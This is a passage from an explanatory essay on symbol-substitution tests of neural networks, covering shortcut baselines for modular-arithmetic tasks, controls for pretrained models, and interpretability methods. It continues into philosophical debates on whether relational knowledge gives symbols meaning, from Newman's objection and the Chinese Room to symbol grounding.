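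Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, prevented this by changing the spelling of the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They couldn't shuffle the letters freely, because the grammar often depends on relations between sounds. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i, *-suz* after o or u, *-süz* after ö or ü, and *-sız* after a or ı. If a substitution separated e from i, the solver would lose the pattern that links the suffix to the vowel before it. They therefore wrote rules for each problem that let them swap whole pairs of vowels but not split a pair. These substitutions preserve the relations needed for the solution, as an automorphism preserves the relations of a group.

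The best of the models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and 0.48 on the altered ones, where 1 means every answer is exactly right. GPT-5 had the highest score on the altered problems, but scored only 0.31 on the hardest of them. More reasoning improved scores here too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with extended reasoning and 0.30 without it, and o3-mini scored 0.31 on its high reasoning setting and 0.13 on its low one.

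Part of the drop may come from the strange spelling rather than the loss of knowledge about the languages. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, and those who got the altered versions did 5.7% worse than those who got the originals. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad had checked a sample of the altered problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

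## How to design a substitution test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small transformer, trained from scratch, can learn addition modulo 13, which is addition on a clock with 13 hours. The researcher replaces the hours with the letters A to M in random order and writes out all 169 sums. The network trains on 118 of them (70%) and is tested on the other 51. Guessing would get one answer in 13 right, or about 8%. A network that scores 65% has learned something, but it may not have learned to add.

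### What shortcuts would score

One shortcut relies only on the fact that order makes no difference. If the training sums include F ∘ C = J, the network can answer C ∘ F by copying J. Of the 169 cells, 156 combine two different letters and so have a mirror image, which is in the training data with a probability of about 0.7. The other 13, such as F ∘ F, are their own mirror images. The network can therefore copy the answer for

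156/169 × 0.7 = 0.646

of the held-out cells. Guessing the remaining 0.354 adds 0.354/13 = 0.027, for a total of about 67%.

Another shortcut relies only on the fact that no letter appears twice in a row or column. Suppose the answer to the held-out sum C ∘ F is J. A wrong answer, such as M, appears once elsewhere in C's row and once elsewhere in F's column. The network can rule M out if it trained on either cell, so M survives only if both are missing, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the network guesses among J and whichever of the 12 wrong answers survive, its average score is

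(1 − (1 − *q*)¹³) / 13*q*,

where *q* is the probability that a wrong answer survives. With *q* = 0.09, this is 0.707/1.17, or about 60%.

Together, the two shortcuts score about 95%, much higher than either alone. If the mirror image is missing, the network can still use the mirror images of the other cells in the row and column. It can then usually rule out a wrong answer unless four particular cells are all missing, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The same method would work on any symmetric table in which each letter appears once in every row and column, whether or not the table describes a clock.

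The researcher can block copying by putting each sum and its reverse in the same set, either training or held-out. Training on fewer cells weakens elimination. With 30% of the cells in training, *q* rises to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the score from elimination falls to about 16%. The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers for each design.

| Cells in training | How the researcher splits them | Copying | Elimination | Both |
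|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | At random | 67 | 60 | 95 |
| 70% | Both orders together | 8 | 58 | 58 |
| 30% | At random | 33 | 16 | 48 |
| 30% | Both orders together | 8 | 15 | 15 |

Elimination does slightly worse when both orders stay together because the row and column of a cell such as F ∘ F then contain the same information. These figures assume that the network eliminates answers only once. With 70% of the cells in training, about a third of the held-out cells have only one possible answer, so a solver could fill those in and eliminate again, as in a Sudoku. With 30% in training, only about one held-out cell in 3,000 has a single possible answer.

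Jeong and colleagues write that their networks could generalise only by learning the composition rule, since the test contained no new elements. This is nearly true for their S₅ table. It has 120 symbols and 40% of its cells were in training, so elimination would score about 2%. The claim would be wrong for the 13-hour clock with a random 70% of cells in training, where elimination would score much higher.

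Networks don't necessarily use the shortcuts available to them. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) tested whether a network gave the same answer to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, and found that under ordinary training it did not, even on the training sums, until it generalised. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes networks as first memorising, then acquiring symmetries such as this one, and finally arranging the symbols geometrically. A researcher who uses a random split should therefore report separate scores for held-out sums with and without a mirror image in the training set.

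### The cost of a strict split

Blocking the shortcuts can also prevent the network from learning. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues trained transformers on half the sums of a 97-hour clock. With a random split, the networks memorised first and generalised later. When the researchers kept both orders of each sum on the same side of the split, held-out accuracy remained low in ten runs with different splits and starting weights. Generalisation gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together towards 70%.

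The strict split, which keeps both orders of a pair together, removes information as well as a shortcut. Half the table then includes only 50% of the pairs, whereas a random half includes at least one order of about 75%. More training data can make up for this. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024), networks that saw only one order of each sum on a 53-hour clock reached at most 85% accuracy on held-out sums when trained on half the data, but generalised when trained on 80%.

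Failure on the strictest 13-hour test would be weak evidence that a network can't learn addition, because the network may have had too few examples. The test leaves it with about 27 of the 91 distinct sums. Someone who knew that the letters formed a clock could usually work out the rest, because 27 equations are normally enough to find 13 unknown positions. A network starts without that knowledge and may need far more examples. Even on a 113-hour clock with a random split, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 or 20% of the cells had not generalised after 40,000 passes through the data. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also found a dataset size below which networks only memorise.

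A larger clock solves most of this problem. For a clock with *p* hours, elimination scores roughly 1/(*pq*) once *p* is large. On a 113-hour clock, a researcher can train on 70% of the cells, keep both orders together, and still hold elimination to about 10%. It also helps to repeat the test with different amounts of training data and compare each score with its own baseline.

The researcher can also change the rule. If the hidden numbers follow *a* ∘ *b* = 3*a* + 5*b* + 2 modulo 13, each letter still appears once in every row and column, but reversing two different letters always changes the answer. Copying the answer from the reversed pair then always fails, so the researcher can use a random split. Networks learned modular arithmetic tables of this kind in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

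As a final check on the design, the researcher can train the same network on a random table in which each letter appears once in every row and column. Accuracy well above the elimination baseline would suggest that answers had leaked into the training data. For networks trained from scratch with a separate embedding for each letter, trying several substitution tables adds little, because the names make no difference on average. Repeating the test with new splits and starting weights is more useful, especially with only 51 held-out cells, where a single cell changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

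### Extending the test to new letters

A network trained on sums in A to M can't be expected to answer sums in N to Z without some information about which role each new letter plays. The researcher can instead assign the 13 roles to different letters in every training sequence, show 51 of the sums with their answers, and ask the network to answer another. Some letters can be held out of training for the final test. The baselines in the table still apply, but they use the sums shown in the sequence instead of the training cells.

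Success with new letters can be misleading if the training letters gave the network no easier way to solve the problem than learning the rule. For one task in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model from Google, to recognise palindromes written in ten letters, then tested it on strings written in ten different letters. It correctly classified all the palindromes and 90% of the other strings, which looks like good evidence that it had learned the rule.

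In another version, all the palindromes in training used one set of letters and all the other strings used another. The researchers then swapped the sets for the test. T5 got 7% of the palindromes right and none of the other strings, so it had evidently learned which letters went with which answer. When 10% of the training examples broke this association, accuracy rose to about 90%. On a harder task, deciding whether any letter in a string occurred twice, accuracy stayed at 30% or lower.

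A good test should include questions for which the rule and a learned preference for particular letters give different answers. In the clock test, every letter is the answer equally often in the full table but not in a sample of 51 sums, so the researcher can include questions whose correct answer has rarely been an answer in the sequence.

### Controls for pretrained models

A pretrained model already has learned associations with digits and letters, so the researcher needs to compare its performance on the same sums in both notations. The items should be paired, with each sum appearing once in each notation with the same wording, examples and order of facts. Otherwise, one set may be harder. Pairing also shows which sums the model gets right only with digits and which only with letters, while comparing two averages shows only the net difference.

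Researchers should draw several substitution tables when testing a pretrained model, because the letters in any one table may happen to form a familiar abbreviation or suggest a misleading order. QwQ-32B's scores on the renamed planning puzzles, for example, varied widely with the choice of words. Researchers should treat the variation between tables as part of the uncertainty. Asking more questions with the same table would not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

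A separate test of symbol look-up can show how much of a drop in accuracy could come from misreading the table. The researcher gives the model the table and asks it to convert single symbols in both directions, without any addition. A clock sum needs three conversions, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time and added perfectly would get 0.95³, or 86%, of the sums right. Look-up errors alone could then explain a score of 85% with letters, but not a score of 40%. The look-up test should use prompts as long as those in the main test, since a model may read a short table more reliably than one surrounded by a page of rules.

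Each replacement should take up the same number of tokens as the original, so that length and tokenisation can't explain a difference in performance. Putting spaces between symbols can stop the tokeniser from joining them. The reasoning budget should also be large enough for both versions. If the model often reaches the limit in one of them, the researcher should raise the limit and run both again.

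A random substitution draws a new replacement for every occurrence of a symbol. It tests for clues that survive the change of symbols. The solved sums then contain no usable information about the clock, so any score well above 8% must come from something else, such as a pattern in the order of the questions. In ordinary text, random substitution serves as a baseline instead, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

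A model may recognise the disguised task. Thirteen symbols and a table of sums strongly suggest clock arithmetic, and a model that recognises it can convert the letters to numbers and add. The researcher can look for signs of this in the written reasoning and ask the model afterwards what the task was. A stronger check is to include a rule that is unlikely to be in the model's training data under any name, such as 3*a* + 5*b* + 2. If the examples are enough to work out both rules, but the model does well on ordinary clock addition and poorly on the new rule, recognition probably explains much of its success.

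### A score for dependence on familiar symbols

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, reduce the effect of substitution to one number. Their benchmark gives models examples of a transformation, such as swapping cells in a grid, and asks them to apply it to a new input. For 351 of the tasks, the rule doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, so the researchers could replace the symbols and test the models again. The symbolic dependency score is

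Δ = accuracy before replacement − accuracy after replacement.

A larger score is supposed to mean that the model relies more on familiar symbols. The table gives some of the results and the drop as a share of the original accuracy.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Score (points) | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 17.7 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 5 |
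| GPT-5.2 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.7 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Qwen3-8B failed every task in both versions, so it has a score of zero, which looks ideal. A model can't lose more points than it had, so the score makes weak models look less dependent on symbols than they may be. The two Gemini models have similar scores, but one lost a fifth of its correct answers and the other lost a third. Very easy tasks can also hide a difference if a model is capable enough to do well on both versions.

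The score also combines several possible causes of failure. A model may lose points because it misreads the new symbols, because they split into different tokens, because it runs out of room to reason, or because its method depended on the old symbols. In *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version, called the Memory Dependence Score, that added another difficulty. It stated each rule in the original symbols, so models had to connect the two notations. They intended the score to accompany ordinary accuracy, and reading the two together avoids the mistake with Qwen3-8B.

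Small scores are hard to interpret without the paired results. Claude's score of 1.7 points is a net loss of six tasks out of 351. If it lost six tasks and gained none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it lost 30 and gained 24, the difference would be consistent with chance, but the model's result would have changed on 54 tasks, which can't be seen from the score alone.

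### Why correct answers don't identify the method

Even a test with all these controls measures only the model's answers. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that the usual argument from answers to rules needs a further premise, that the model would fail without the rule. Without that premise, the model's success at a task the rule describes doesn't show that the model has internalised the rule.

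Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call a rule abstract if it doesn't refer to particular inputs. "Map any input to itself" is abstract, but "map A to A and B to B" is not. The two rules give the same answers when A and B are the only inputs. Testing with new symbols helps to tell the rules apart, but a model might treat a new letter like an old one because their embeddings are similar. The researchers conclude that tests based only on inputs and outputs cannot reliably rule out explanations of this kind.

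The baselines for the 13-hour clock show how well a network could do by copying or elimination alone. A score far above 15% in the strictest design makes those two explanations very unlikely. It does not rule out a shortcut nobody has thought of, and even a perfect score would not show which of several correct methods of addition the network used.

In 2023, researchers who examined networks' internal calculations reported two methods of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In the clock method, which Nanda and colleagues described, the network adds angles. In the pizza method, it adds two points on a circle as arrows from the centre, which gives an arrow that points halfway between them and whose length depends on how far apart they are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined networks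 of both kinds that add on a 59-hour clock. They looked at whole groups of neurons instead of single ones and found nearly the same disc-shaped arrangement in both, which fits the pizza description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* had already described both kinds as forms of one more general algorithm. The networks' answers could not have shown whether they used different methods, and the first internal analyses apparently didn't settle this either.

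### Reading activity and changing it

In the clock test, a researcher might train a probe to recover each letter's hour from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not be using it.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add on a 31-hour clock. At various points they fitted a separate output layer, or probe, to the network's internal activity, using only the training sums and leaving the network unchanged. The probe reached 90% accuracy on held-out sums more than 3,000 training steps before the network's own output did. During that time, a researcher who looked only at the probe would have concluded that the network could add, although it was still getting many held-out sums wrong.

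In a causal intervention, the researcher changes the network's internal activity and checks whether its answer changes as predicted. If a network stores the 13 letters on circles, rotating the activity for one input by the angle for one hour should move the answer forward by one hour. This should work for held-out sums as well as training sums. As a control, the researcher can make a change of the same size in a random direction, which should not move the answer by exactly one hour.

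Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes because they test what the network's answers depend on. But they don't guarantee that the explanation is right, as Wu and colleagues showed for the coset interventions. A good intervention is therefore one for which the explanation being tested predicts a precise result that rival explanations don't.

### Replacing a network's representations with an equation

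In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal representations of several networks with the output of an equation. They hypothesized that networks represent a structure by pairing its elements, called fillers, with positions, called roles. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object.

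Simply adding the lists of numbers for the elements would lose their order. If Q is (2, 1) and M is (0, 3), then Q M and M Q both give (2, 4). The equation instead multiplies every number for a filler by every number for its role. If the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), this puts the first letter's numbers in one pair of places and the second letter's in another. Q M then becomes (2, 1, 0, 3), and M Q becomes (0, 3, 2, 1). The full equation is

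representation = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is a filler, *r*ᵢ is its role and ⊗ is this multiplication. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may not be visible in the numbers.

Their method, DISCOVER, adjusts the numbers in the equation until its output closely matches the network's representations. The researchers then feed the equation's output into the rest of the network and check whether it still gives the right answers. They first tried this on small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each role recorded a letter's distance from both ends of the list, average accuracy was 97.3% for one combination of design and task and above 99% for the other eleven. An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their positions did poorly.

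McCoy and colleagues next studied how seven language models represent the full stop after a list or sentence. A newly trained decoder could often reconstruct the preceding words from this representation, and also from the equation's version of it. But this was a kind of probe, because the decoder gave the answers instead of the language model. They therefore ran a more demanding test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, using arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of sentence transformation. In all 25 layers, they replaced the model's representations of the varying parts of the input with the equation's versions, then let the model produce the answer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy was at most 2.4 points below that of the unaltered model.

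They also used the equation to change one element at a time. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the part of the representation for 3 and added the part for 8. If the edit worked, the model would answer −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They could also move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted answer in 90.3% of cases on average.

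The researchers also checked that the equation wasn't just storing every pairing of filler and role separately. They fitted it without certain pairings, such as C in third position, and tested it on examples that contained them. It usually did much better than placing the leftover elements at random, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. The networks' own training hadn't excluded these pairings, so the test examines how they represent familiar combinations and doesn't show that they can handle new ones. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail on new combinations.

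This is good evidence that the models' answers depend on structured representations, but it doesn't explain how the networks build those representations or calculate with them. The researchers also had to propose the roles in advance, and an equation can succeed even if its roles are more detailed than the ones the network uses. McCoy and colleagues argue from the 90.3% average that networks only approximate symbol systems. Some of the shortfall from 100% could come from imperfect edits, so it is an uncertain measure of how far the networks depart from exact symbols.

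### What each result would show

The table assumes that the researcher has repeated the test often enough to exclude chance.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A network trained from scratch gets the training sums right but doesn't beat the shortcuts on held-out sums | It memorised or used shortcuts. With more data it might still learn the relations. |
| It scores far above the combined shortcuts | It learned relations among these symbols that go beyond copying and elimination. |
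| It fails on new letters without any clue to their roles | None, because no learner could succeed. |
| It succeeds on new letters when given solved sums, even where letter habits would mislead it | It can apply the relations to other symbols. |
| A pretrained model does worse with new symbols and also fails the look-up test | It may be misreading the symbols, so the drop is weak evidence about the rule. |
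| It does worse although look-up, length, tokenisation and reasoning budget don't explain the drop | Its performance depends on familiar symbols. |
| It scores close to zero with both old and new symbols | None about dependence on symbols, because the task is too hard for it. |
| It does equally well with new symbols and recognises the task | It can match the disguised task to one it knows. It may not be able to work from the new relations alone. |
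| It does equally well on an unfamiliar rule in several sets of symbols | It can work from the relations it is given. |
| A probe finds the structure but changing that structure has no effect on the answers | The information is present, but there is no evidence that the network uses it. |
| Precise changes to the structure produce the predicted answers, including on held-out cases | The network's answers depend on that structure, although other mechanisms may contribute. |

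## Whether knowing the relations amounts to meaning or understanding

Passing every test described so far would not settle whether a network's symbols mean anything. Part of that question is mathematical, because we can work out exactly how much a table of relations determines about its symbols. The other part, what else meaning requires, has long been disputed.

### What the clock's tables fix

Someone who has the 25 letter sums but not the key can try all 120 ways of matching the five letters to the numbers 0 to 4. Four of the 120 ways make every sum true.

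| Letter | Original key | Doubled | Tripled | Multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the original key, T ∘ B = Q means 1 + 2 = 3. In the doubled key it means 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true on a five-hour clock. Each column therefore gives an automorphism, a relabelling that preserves the clock's relations. There are no other automorphisms, because K must be zero and the value of T (1, 2, 3 or 4) determines the rest.

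The clock's multiplication table shows which letter is "one", which the sums alone can't do. T is the only letter that leaves every letter unchanged in multiplication, so T is 1, and the sums then give the other letters. The multiplication table alone would not identify every letter, because swapping 2 and 3 leaves every product true.

With both tables, every letter has exactly one possible place, but nothing links Q to three apples. A shopkeeper who packs apples in bags of five could use the letters to record how many are left over. Three loose apples and four more fill one bag and leave two, just as 3 + 4 = 2 on the clock, so the tables fit the apples and the clock equally well.

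### Newman's objection

In 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the external world, that is, how things are related and not what they are. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. His reason, as *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (Bueno and Meier, 2019) explains, was that any collection of things can be given any structure if it has the right number of members.

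We can replace K, T, B, Q and H with a kettle, a mug, a spoon, a plate and a fork, and define an operation that combines these objects as the letter table combines the letters, so that a mug and a mug give a spoon. The operation is only a list of 25 entries, so it doesn't have to describe anything that happens when someone puts two mugs together. Some operation on these objects therefore has the clock's structure, but the same is true of any five objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes the philosophers Demopoulos and Friedman, who concluded from this that "only cardinality questions are open to discovery". Cardinality is the number of things in a collection.

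One response is that a relation is more than a list of the things it connects. "Taller than" and "neither shorter than nor the same height as" pick out the same pairs of people, but Bueno and Meier consider them different relations. Other philosophers count only natural or causally significant relations, which would exclude the kitchen operation. Bueno and Meier also say that a scientific theory must specify what its structure is about, such as particles, genes or markets. All these replies avoid Newman's conclusion by adding something to the structure, which implies that structure alone isn't enough.

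Structural knowledge is still worth something. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes between knowing only that some relations have a given structure, which is nearly trivial, and knowing the structure of the relations between objects without knowing which objects they are, which is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also argues that Newman failed to show that structural claims are uninformative. A network trained on the letter clock has the second kind of knowledge. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to fill 25 cells with five letters, and a network that gets every held-out cell right has found the correct one. Newman's objection concerns the further step from the letters to something outside the text.

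Researchers who look inside networks face a similar difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses results suggesting that finding a match between a network's activity and an algorithm is trivial if there are no limits on how a researcher may map one onto the other. The circles in networks that do clock arithmetic are better evidence than such a match because the mapping is simple and removing the circles makes the networks' answers wrong.

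### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the person follows the rules to choose characters to pass back. The replies read like those of a native speaker, yet the person understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

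Some critics replied that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Others proposed connecting the room to cameras and microphones. In Müller's summary (*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, 2025), Searle answers both groups that the manuals and the sensors supply "just more Chinese".

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the meaning of a system's symbols can belong to the system and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to other words that must be looked up in turn.

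Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad was asking about the meaning of symbols, not about understanding. He was also more optimistic than Searle, in that he thought a system could ground some of its symbols by connecting them to what it senses, and that neural networks could help it do so.

Harnad's solution still relies heavily on relations. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words and shows that definitions alone can't teach all of them, because some definitions are circular. But a reader who already knows a suitable set of words can learn all the others from definitions. In the letter clock, someone who learns only that ∘ means "one movement after another" and that T moves the hand forward one hour can work out what every other letter does.

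Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in 2020. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and listens to two people exchanging messages in English. It becomes so good at predicting the replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. But if the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, Bender and Koller think the octopus won't understand them, because it has no way to connect the words to coconuts. Lederman and Mahowald write in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate. On that definition, text without access to intentions lacks one side of the relation.

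Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the Chinese Room owes much of its appeal to an outdated picture of AI. Searle's rulebook is written in advance and its symbols have no similarities or distances between them, whereas networks learn their own procedures and arrange their symbols in space. One of Kim's examples is the network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock without a programmer supplying the method.

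A better description of the rulebook weakens the intuition behind the Chinese room argument more than the argument itself. The person in the room could do a network's multiplications with pencil and paper and still not know Chinese. The dispute then returns to whether the whole system could understand something that the person doesn't, and the better description doesn't settle that.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

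Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. There is no object to point at for "justice", and there can't be one for "perpetual motion machine", yet both terms have meaning. We can also imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass or exist only online, even though we didn't have them in mind when we learned the term. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, so the term's meaning depends on its connections to payment, letters and delivery.

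Piantadosi and Hill use a conceptual-role account, in which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Language models learn from text that people wrote using such concepts, so the text contains evidence about those relations. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that models probably capture important parts of meaning, though not all of it. The octopus in their example doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it knows other things about coconuts, much as people knew something about water before they knew its chemical composition. Reference is only one part of a concept's role, and some concepts have no referent.

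*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) gives relations an even larger role, treating each basic expression's meaning as determined by its relations to the others.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, list several problems with conceptual-role accounts. If every connection contributes to meaning, a change anywhere in the system might alter the meaning of every word. It is also hard to derive a sentence's truth conditions from the relations among symbols. Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, required the roles to include connections to sensory input and behaviour, which a text-only model does not straightforwardly have.

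The clock also poses a problem for the view that meaning is only position in a structure. Under addition alone, T, B, Q and H occupy equivalent positions, since an automorphism can carry any of them to any other, so it is hard to see how position could give them four different meanings. A defender of the view could reply that ordinary words have so many relations that no such symmetry survives, just as the multiplication table removes it from the clock. This reply is plausible, and researchers can partly test it.

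### Matching words to pictures without examples

Suppose one network is trained on text and another on photographs, with no data showing which words go with which pictures. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck" in the first network, and photographs of cats and dogs are closer to each other than to photographs of trucks in the second, these distances might be enough to match words to pictures. For ten categories, a computer can try all 3,628,800 matchings and choose the one that makes the distances agree best.

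*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues that did this with up to 100% accuracy on a set of ten categories. A more scalable version of the method classified 51.1% of images correctly on a standard ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing. In another study by Aho and colleagues, a simulated learner had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing them with concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83.

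The hypothesis is that text, images, sound and brain activity share a common structure when turned into lists of numbers. Anders Søgaard, whom Ramidi and Scharp quote, explains that text would share this structure because words that people use together tend to refer to things that occur together. For example, someone describing a hike is likely to mention a mountain, a trail and camping. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that these patterns are enough to ground a model's words if the world caused the patterns in the right way.

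Newman's objection has less force here because the researchers choose the relation, similarity, in advance and can't invent a new one to guarantee a fit. Symmetry still matters, however, because the same procedure applied to the clock's addition table would find four equally good matches and could only pick one at random. Its success with ordinary categories suggests that their pattern of similarities is less symmetrical.

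The evidence for larger claims is weaker. Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that standard embedding methods might themselves make different kinds of data look alike. Kim cites Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent overall similarity between models disappeared after they corrected for network size, although concepts close together in one model still tended to be close together in another.

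Ramidi and Scharp also reject what other researchers call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that the shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. "Dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese, even though dragons don't exist. The same example suggests that a model can't use a shared pattern to determine which of its words refer to real things.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest giving the octopus a camera. It could then search for a mapping between its images and the islanders' words, and even produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that text contains nothing useful for finding referents. But Bender and Koller had ruled out giving the octopus anything besides text.

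### Words with a history

Other philosophers think that reference depends mainly on where a word came from. In the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to the original naming. Someone can use the name to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them, or while having false beliefs about them.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to text-only models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They argue that a model's words, unlike shapes that ants happen to trace in sand, may belong to a human practice of using "apple" for apples. They are responding to the objection that a model that outputs "Apples are fruits" has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges, so its words might be no more meaningful than the ants' shapes.

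Kripke thought that speakers who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. It is unclear whether language models have intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers argue that a model's design can replace an intention because training makes it continue past usage, while others drop the requirement. Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder case, in which a model invents a name for something it has just made, such as part of a picture drawn in text characters, so there is no past usage to continue. They suggest that the model may count as having intentions if attributing them best explains its behaviour.

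On this approach, a researcher's key matters even if the network never receives it. If one researcher generates letter sums by replacing 1 with T, T might inherit a connection to the number one. If another generates the same sums from rotations of a pentagon, T might refer to a rotation, even though the networks trained on the sums in each case could have identical weights.

### Correspondences that a system uses

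Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, looks for meaning in how a system uses its internal structure. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids. For Williams, a correspondence grounds a representation only if the system's processing responds to the internal relations and its success depends on how well those relations match the things they are supposed to represent.

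The first condition is fairly easy to test. In one experiment Williams describes, researchers found that a language model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to its internal activity. When they added the same list while the model was processing another country, this often produced or promoted that country's capital, though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second condition is harder because it depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people hadn't heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital, even though it correctly predicted what most people would write. Williams proposes deciding what counts as success by looking at which results the training rewarded. Training to predict text rewards likely words, whether or not the statements they form are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière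 argue that later training on human judgements can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world.

A network trained on the letter clock meets the first condition, because its answers depend on its circles. But success for the network just means matching the table, which it would do equally well if every clock in the world disappeared. So on Williams's account, it is hard to see how the network could represent clocks.

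### A link between scenes and speech

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a network words become connected to situations. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what was happening. Each word had one token in the notes and a different token in speech. The two tokens for "book" started out unrelated, so the network had to learn that they belonged together.

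In one test, the note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers compared the probability of the spoken token for "book" with its probability when the note mentioned a toy instead. Their measure of grounding is the average of

log [P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | different scene)].

If the right scene raises the probability from 5% to 20%, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. Over 100 common nouns, the networks learned to use the matching scene, and how often words occurred together couldn't fully explain this. In transformers, attention heads in the middle layers carried information from the scene to the point where the network predicted the next word. State-space models, a newer alternative to transformers, also learned the connection, but LSTMs, an older design that compresses earlier input into a running summary, did not.

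The scene in this experiment is itself a string of tokens, so the model still only connects symbols to other symbols, as in Harnad's dictionary example. Wu, Ma and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the notes with photographs processed by a vision network that had trained without text, which is much closer to what Harnad proposed. Searle could still object that the vision network's numbers are more uninterpreted symbols, like the Chinese characters in his thought experiment, and no discovery about attention heads would refute that objection.

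### What each view predicts about substitution

The table lists what each view seems to imply. The entries are inferences, because these arguments are about meaning in general, not substitution tests.

| View | If a network does well with arbitrary symbols | If a pretrained model does worse with new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Searle, Harnad, Bender and Koller | It has mastered the form, and its symbols still have no meaning of their own. | It depended on familiar forms, which may have been just as ungrounded. |
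| Piantadosi and Hill | It has acquired part of the symbols' meaning. | The new symbols have not fully taken over the old roles. |
| Ramidi and Scharp | Its symbols may share a structure with perception if the text reflects human experience. | The model has not recovered enough of that structure from the new symbols. |
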